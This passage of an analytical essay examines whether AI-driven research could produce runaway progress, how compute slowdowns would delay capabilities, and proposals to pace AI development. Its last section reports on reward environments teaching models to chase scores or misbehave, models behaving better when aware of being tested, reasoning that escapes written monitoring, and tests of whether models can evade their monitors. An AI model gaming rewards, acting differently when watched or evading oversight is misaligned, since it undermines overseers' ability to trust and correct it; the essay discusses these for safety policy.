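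The threshold could also be wrong by enough to reverse the answer. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that software efficiency grows 3× a year, but they also cite a newer estimate of 10×. With the newer figure, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, below the 9% from Anthropic's survey. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, so research effort may be growing much faster than 3× a year, which would lower r and raise the threshold.

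A different calculation makes the runaway look harder to reach. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures that imply a one-point gain in ECI is equivalent to running 15% to 30% more copies of the AI. If companies spend their research budgets efficiently, 1% more AI labour raises total research effort by 1% times AI labour's share of the budget. For each point to raise research effort by 15%, AI labour would therefore have to account for at least half of research spending, and perhaps all of it. No company has published that share, and the estimate of what a point is worth is rough because it combines studies of different tasks and older models.

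Averages over many months can hide a change in the loop's strength. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The next ECI point may therefore help them more than the last one did. Naam's claim that progress wasn't accelerating also looks weaker now that METR has published its assessment of Anthropic, which came out five weeks after his essay. But a single doubling of pace doesn't contradict his main argument, because a loop below the threshold can also produce one.

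The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith describes, found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They conclude that ideas are probably getting harder to find. This is evidence that β is above zero, but a runaway only requires β to be smaller than λ. The rising cost would be decisive evidence against a runaway only if it showed that difficulty was growing faster than AI could add research effort.

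In a July 2026 note on their model, two of the researchers who developed it wrote that shortages of data, compute and experiments could make an acceleration fizzle out (METR, 2026). They think none of the evidence is overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Do faster researchers need more chips?

The software feedback loop produces more researchers from a fixed stock of chips, but it doesn't automatically produce more experiments to test their ideas. How much this matters depends on whether careful thought can replace experiments.

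Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the usual formula, research effort depends on compute K and labour L, with a weight γ on compute:

R = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is above 1, labour can largely replace compute. When it is below 1, research needs both, and adding labour cannot raise research effort past a fixed ceiling. The table weights both inputs equally and holds compute fixed.

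| σ | Effort with 100× the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× | 2× |
| 0.8 | 5.3× | 16× |
| 1 | 10× | no limit |
| 2 | 30× | no limit |

A shortage of experiments could therefore prevent any speedup, or still allow progress to become several times faster. If σ is below 1, runaway progress is possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which researchers consider unlikely.

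Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used 27 yearly observations to see how far these companies shifted from people to chips between 2014 and 2024, as computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages.

The first specification counts raw research compute and gives a σ of 2.58, which means a company could replace much of its compute with better thinking. The second counts how many experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. As those models grow, each such experiment takes more compute. This specification gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers don't help without extra experiments.

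Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the value at which a runaway becomes possible. The second has a worse problem because they assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one figure for how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024. The number of large experiments a company could run therefore never changed in their data. Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different figure from Epoch AI, which estimated that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

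Small experiments are one way around the compute shortage. If researchers can predict how a method will work in a full-sized run from a test a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand tests with the compute one full-sized run would use. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI is no better than people at making these predictions. If it became steadily better, the same chips would yield more useful experiments each year, which would raise the limit on research progress.

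Counting compute as an input also changes what the historical estimates of r mean. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses continuous yearly growth rates of 1.1 for software, 0.85 for researchers and 1.3 for research compute. Comparing software with researchers alone gives an r of about 1.3. If compute has a weight of two thirds, total research effort grew at 1.15, and r falls to about 0.96. In a software feedback loop, only labour grows, and its weight is one third, so with σ at 1, r would have to exceed 3 for a runaway. Even the top of the range from 1.2 to 1.9 is well below that.

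Anyone who expects runaway progress must therefore think that labour can replace compute more easily than this, or that compute's weight is less than two thirds. Ho and Whitfill propose testing this by giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper test, in which companies ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

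### Methods that pay off only in large runs

Some methods, like the transformer, have a larger advantage in larger training runs. They can make r look higher than it would be on a fixed stock of chips, because past measurements come from a period when training compute was rising fast. In the loop, a new method would have to improve on existing ones at today's scale.

Davidson illustrates the problem with made-up numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. Matching the 2026 model with the old methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. But at the 2025 scale, the new methods might have been only 2.5 times as efficient. The smaller number is the right one to predict what happens when compute stops growing.

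Davidson expects the real correction to be small, but in his example it lowers r by about a quarter, which would reduce an estimate of 1.2 to 0.9 and an estimate of 1.9 to 1.4. Even a small correction can change the answer when the estimate is close to the threshold.

The same effect could limit progress directly. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, better methods improve models only up to a level set by training compute. Past that level, AI researchers could keep inventing better methods, but models wouldn't improve without larger training runs. The real limit is probably less sharp, and gains from better reinforcement learning or data may depend much less on scale than gains from better network design.

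### Why a successful loop must level off

The first obstacle to runaway growth may be the time it takes to train each new model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time needed for each round of AI improvement shrinks towards zero. If that time is fixed, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it stays finite at every date.

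For example, suppose A starts at 1 and each generation of AI adds A² to it. Over four generations, A grows to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806. If each generation takes three months, A reaches 1,806 in a year. Each further increase takes another three months, so A is always finite. In the equivalent model with continuous improvement, A becomes infinite in a finite time.

In the runaway case tabulated earlier, software doubles in less than three months once A passes about 70. The largest pretraining runs now take three to four months. To keep up that pace, developers would have to shorten their runs or make each generation more than twice as good as the last. They could do both for a while, since better methods let them reach the same result in less time. But training runs and the tests before and after them each take some minimum amount of time.

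Progress could also stall because AI improves only some parts of the work. Cunningham and colleagues consider two processes that start out using equal amounts of compute. If AI improves one until it needs almost no compute, total efficiency only doubles, and further progress depends on the other. AI may be best at problems where it can quickly check the answer, such as making code run faster, but those gains can be limited. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

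The distance to physical limits is much greater. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold. It compares AI with the human brain:

1. A person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. A future model trained with 10²⁹ FLOP, and no more capable than a person, would need 100,000 times as much. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore save five orders of magnitude.
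2. The brain isn't the limit. People spend little of their lives in focused study, their learning material could be better, and evolution had to work within biological constraints. Forethought allows another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for this.
3. The total is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

In recent years, each thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced roughly one GPT generation of progress, according to Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion*. If that relationship held far beyond present models, an increase of twelve orders of magnitude would produce roughly four generations.

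The estimate's starting point of 10²⁹ FLOP now looks too high, since no known training run comes near it. If a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP matched a person's abilities, the same reasoning would leave 7 to 13 orders of magnitude of possible improvement. The allowance for improving on the brain is also largely guesswork, and Forethought presents the estimate as a rough research note.

Better chips could add about two orders of magnitude of compute with present technology, and about six before reaching the physical minimum for the energy ordinary computation needs. Building more chips could add another five using solar energy collected on Earth. But both require factories, and the software feedback loop is faster only because it isn't delayed by them.

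## What would slower compute growth do to capabilities?

Slower compute growth would probably slow AI progress considerably without stopping it. The most explicit published forecast implies that if compute growth halves, growth in the length of tasks AI can complete also halves. But the forecast assumes that AI doesn't speed up AI research, and such a speedup could reduce the effect. Companies can also slow down by choice, as Anthropic did in November 2026, but postponing one training run changes little while research continues.

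### From compute to task length

Several things could force a slowdown. Export controls already limit some developers, and money may limit the rest from about 2028 or 2029. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower growth would do to METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Their argument has four steps:

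1. The time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by A, the efficiency of current methods.
2. Researchers improve methods by running experiments. Whitfill and colleagues use the same equation for ideas as the feedback model, but they count only the compute for experiments, E, as research effort. If E grows steadily, A ends up growing λ/β times as fast.
3. Let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Then, with all growth rates on a logarithmic scale, growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + λ/β × growth of E).
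4. If a company always splits its research compute between training and experiments in the same proportion, C and E both grow at the rate of the total, g. Therefore growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.

The time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant. If γ is constant, growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute. The table assumes that compute growth of 4× a year produced METR's original doubling time of seven months.

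| Compute growth per year | Time horizon doubles every | Time to get from two-day tasks to one-month tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 7 months | 2 years |
| 2× | 14 months | 4 years |
| 1.5× | 24 months | nearly 7 years |

Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45, which implies that, with methods held fixed, ten times the training compute would let models complete tasks 2.8 times as long. This is about twice the effect that scaling laws for loss predict. When a company slows its compute growth, its training runs grow more slowly and its researchers get fewer new experiments. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, which would make these two losses nearly equal.

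To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. Models in each family share the same methods, so if γ is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation within them, and 95% after adjusting for how far each model's training was from the best balance of model size and training text. The test covered about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it included only two families, and most of the time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks. The line also levelled off slightly at the top, which could mean that returns diminish.

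### When month-long tasks arrive

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on estimates of OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025, which they reconstructed from tax filings and Epoch AI's data. They extended these estimates to 2030 using OpenAI's own spending forecast, which The Information reported in September 2025. In this projection, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028, then more slowly. They assumed that growth after 2030 would continue at the 2029–2030 rate.

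In this scenario, AI reaches 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 under the simple trend. It reaches 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than it would under that trend. Whitfill and colleagues present the scenario mainly as an illustration.

Harder milestones slip further because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. Suppose the growth rate falls to a fraction f of its old value. A milestone that was n years away when the slowdown began now takes n/f years, so the delay is

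n × (1/f − 1).

If growth falls to a third of its old rate, a milestone one year away arrives two years late, and a milestone three years away arrives six years late. Models reach any given task length later at 80% reliability than at 50%, so the slowdown delays the 80% milestone by more.

Diminishing returns would make the delays longer. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute grows, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven. They therefore treat their main results as a lower bound if returns diminish, and as an upper bound if returns increase.

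Recent progress has made the dates in the forecast look too late. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a time horizon of 320 minutes. If a month of work is 167 hours, month-long tasks are five doublings beyond that. At METR's doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, AI would complete them half the time by about September 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. Even at the long-run doubling time of 196 days, that would happen by the middle of 2028. The four-year delay may therefore never apply to month-long tasks at 50% reliability, because AI could pass that milestone before the slowdown. It would apply instead to longer tasks or stricter standards.

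### Progress that compute doesn't explain

Time horizons have grown faster since 2024, although growth in training compute has not sped up. METR found that Anthropic roughly doubled its pace without faster growth in training compute, which casts further doubt on the formula.

To fit the formula, Anthropic would have had to expand its experiments implausibly fast. Suppose training and experiment compute had both been growing 4× a year, and λ/β is 0.95. To double the pace of progress with training compute still growing 4× a year, experiment compute would have to grow nearly 70× a year. Even if progress is only 1.4 times as fast, METR's lower estimate, it would have to grow about 12× a year. Anthropic's whole compute bill has grown about 4× a year, so it could expand experiments that fast only briefly, by moving chips from other uses. Something besides compute must have helped, such as AI assistance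 or better use of reinforcement learning.

Defenders of the formula can reply that these gains may be temporary, like the one-time gain from introducing large-scale RL. Once they run out, growth would again depend on compute.

A temporary speedup in AI progress can save more time if compute growth slows afterwards. One year at double speed puts AI a year ahead of the old trend. If compute growth then falls to a third of its old rate, and progress slows in proportion, gaining that same lead would take three years.

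If AI assistance keeps improving, the gains may last. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this possibility in their main model by assuming that labour of any kind adds nothing. They accept that their forecast would hold only until a software feedback loop took off. In an appendix, they add human researchers, whose numbers at OpenAI have grown about 1.6× a year. In that version, halving compute growth cuts growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

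AI could make the amount of research labour grow much faster than 1.6× a year. If labour grew as fast as compute used to, and kept growing at that rate, halving compute growth would still cut growth in the time horizon by 34% if labour has two thirds of the weight in research, or by 42% if compute does. The effect stays large because larger training runs improve models directly, whether people or AI do the research. A compute slowdown would have a much smaller effect only if labour grew even faster or could replace experiments almost completely.

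Progress would continue if compute stopped growing, as Josh You of Epoch AI has argued, but the equation for ideas shows that it would slow. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that methods have been improving about 3.5× a year, with a wide interval of 1.9× to 37×. If λ is 0.6 and compute freezes, methods would improve about 2.5× in the first year, 1.8× in the second and 1.5× in the third. The time horizon would grow about 1.5×, 1.3× and 1.2× in those years, compared with more than 3× a year before the freeze.

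### Anthropic's six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. On 30 November he announced, as a first step, that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No safety or security incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

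The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Eli Lifland, who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), thinks it is slightly too low.

The estimate is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic is delaying only one training run. During those weeks, its researchers can still test new methods, generate training data and run reinforcement learning on existing models, and the delayed run can use whatever they find. If methods improve 3× a year, a run that starts six weeks later gets about 14% more from the same compute.

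Anthropic's researchers also have a strong model to work with during the delay. 机器之心 reports that the most capable model Anthropic uses internally dates from November and scores 6.9 points above Claude Fable 5.2, its best public model, on the company's own version of ECI. If the delay slows progress only by keeping the next model from researchers for 42 days, then losing two to three days of progress implies that the next model would have made their work just 5% to 7% faster over that period.

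The true effect could be larger. OpenAI's recent losses suggest that pretraining became an important source of progress again in 2026, and a company can't recover every lost week by working on other things. If dangerous capabilities depended entirely on this run, they would arrive the full six weeks later. The delay could also have no effect on when they arrive if another company reaches them first.

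Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to improve future models. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. Lifland's figures and those in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting work. The table shows how much later each milestone would arrive.

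| Waiting period | AI automates AI research | AI automates nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

A 14-day wait delays progress more than a six-week pause in pretraining because it applies to every new model and directly interrupts the feedback loop. Researchers always work with a slightly older assistant, so each generation arrives later and the delays add up. But the effect is limited because the older assistant is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock point out that the resulting delay is well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing could provide.

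These forecasts assume that AI does a large and growing share of the research. If that feedback loop is weaker, researchers would lose less by waiting to use a new model, so a waiting period would delay progress less. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which he calls generous.

Lifland would prefer to limit the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which this use falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. Companies would log every computing job, and auditors would check the records. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat.

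By Whitfill and colleagues' formula, a fixed cap of this kind would delay progress without lowering its long-run rate. Cutting research's share of a company's compute from 66% to 20% would reduce its research compute by a factor of 3.3. If the company's total compute grows 4× a year, its research compute would return to the old level after about ten months and then grow as fast as before, so every later milestone would arrive about ten months late. To keep progress slower for longer, regulators would have to keep lowering the share or limit total compute.

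### Limits based on pretraining loss

A limit on training compute wouldn't stop a company from making better models with the same compute, as Anthropic did in 2026. Pretraining loss falls whether the improvement comes from more chips or from better methods. In his November 2026 essay, Pachocki proposed that developers use pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety standards. As Kaplan describes the plan, each company could adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

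According to 机器之心, loss suits this purpose because it sums up broad ability in one number and doesn't reach a maximum score as quickly as ordinary benchmarks do. It can also be an early sign of abilities that nobody has tested for yet, and companies can measure it before reinforcement learning, which may make a model more dangerous. A limit could matter soon, because OpenAI's unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732. At the rate METR measured for 2026, OpenAI would need about two and a half more months to reach 0.70, where Pachocki's range for transformative abilities begins.

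Kaplan agrees that companies should pace themselves and that loss is an excellent research tool, but he objects to using loss as the limit for three reasons.

**Loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning.** GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's version of ECI. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had a higher loss, 0.902, but scored 149. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that a rule barring models with losses below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had losses of about 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

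A limit could slow progress despite this gap. Ivanov finds that scores rise about half as fast at a fixed loss, and concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result holds for the leading closed models. Companies would also respond to a cap. They could put more effort into RL, which would make the slowdown smaller, or exhaust what RL can do with a fixed base model, which would make it larger. The second possibility is plausible, at least after the first few years, because Khatri and colleagues found in their experiments that a larger model gained more from each unit of RL compute.

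**Companies can easily make loss look worse.** They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add other training objectives, or test the model on data formatted differently from its training data. All of these can raise the measured loss without harming the finished model. Customers don't pay for low loss, so companies have little reason to avoid this. But to lower its ECI score, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the result.

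Loss is sensitive to small changes in the probabilities a model assigns. If a model gave every correct token 10% less probability than it could, its loss would rise by −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, which is about two thirds of OpenAI's whole improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z. It has infinite loss on any text that contains one, but could be arbitrarily capable at everything else. An auditor with access to the model would spot such crude tricks, but might miss an unusual training objective that also had a legitimate purpose.

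Companies would also have to agree on a test, since each now measures loss on its own data. *Don't Worry About the Vase* suggests starting with the change in loss within each company's series of models, which doesn't require a common scale.

**A limit on pretraining could push companies towards riskier training.** Kaplan expects they would apply much more RL to smaller base models, or even move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage. Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments, and one badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave in other ways. The company has linked some of its recent alignment incidents to faulty environments.

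Kaplan published what he calls preliminary evidence that larger base models may be safer, from an automated audit of four Claude models that went through similar later training. Misaligned behaviour fell steadily from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may partly explain its better behaviour.

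There is also a safety argument on the other side, because OpenAI has found that models can do more without written reasoning as their loss falls, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but replies that the models used as monitors can improve at the same time. Evidence from four models from one company isn't enough to tell which danger is greater, but his objection shows that a limit on pretraining would also need some limit on RL.

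Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other measures:

- a score for the finished model's general ability, such as ECI
- direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it
- the extent to which AI speeds up AI research, and how much humans remain involved

The first two fill the gap that RL leaves, but a company can apply them only after it has trained the model, so they are better at keeping a dangerous model out of use than at preventing its creation. The third is closest to what both companies fear, AI improving itself without human oversight. It is also the hardest for outsiders to check, as the heavy redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic showed. Kaplan proposes letting independent evaluators work inside the companies with employee-like access, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this.
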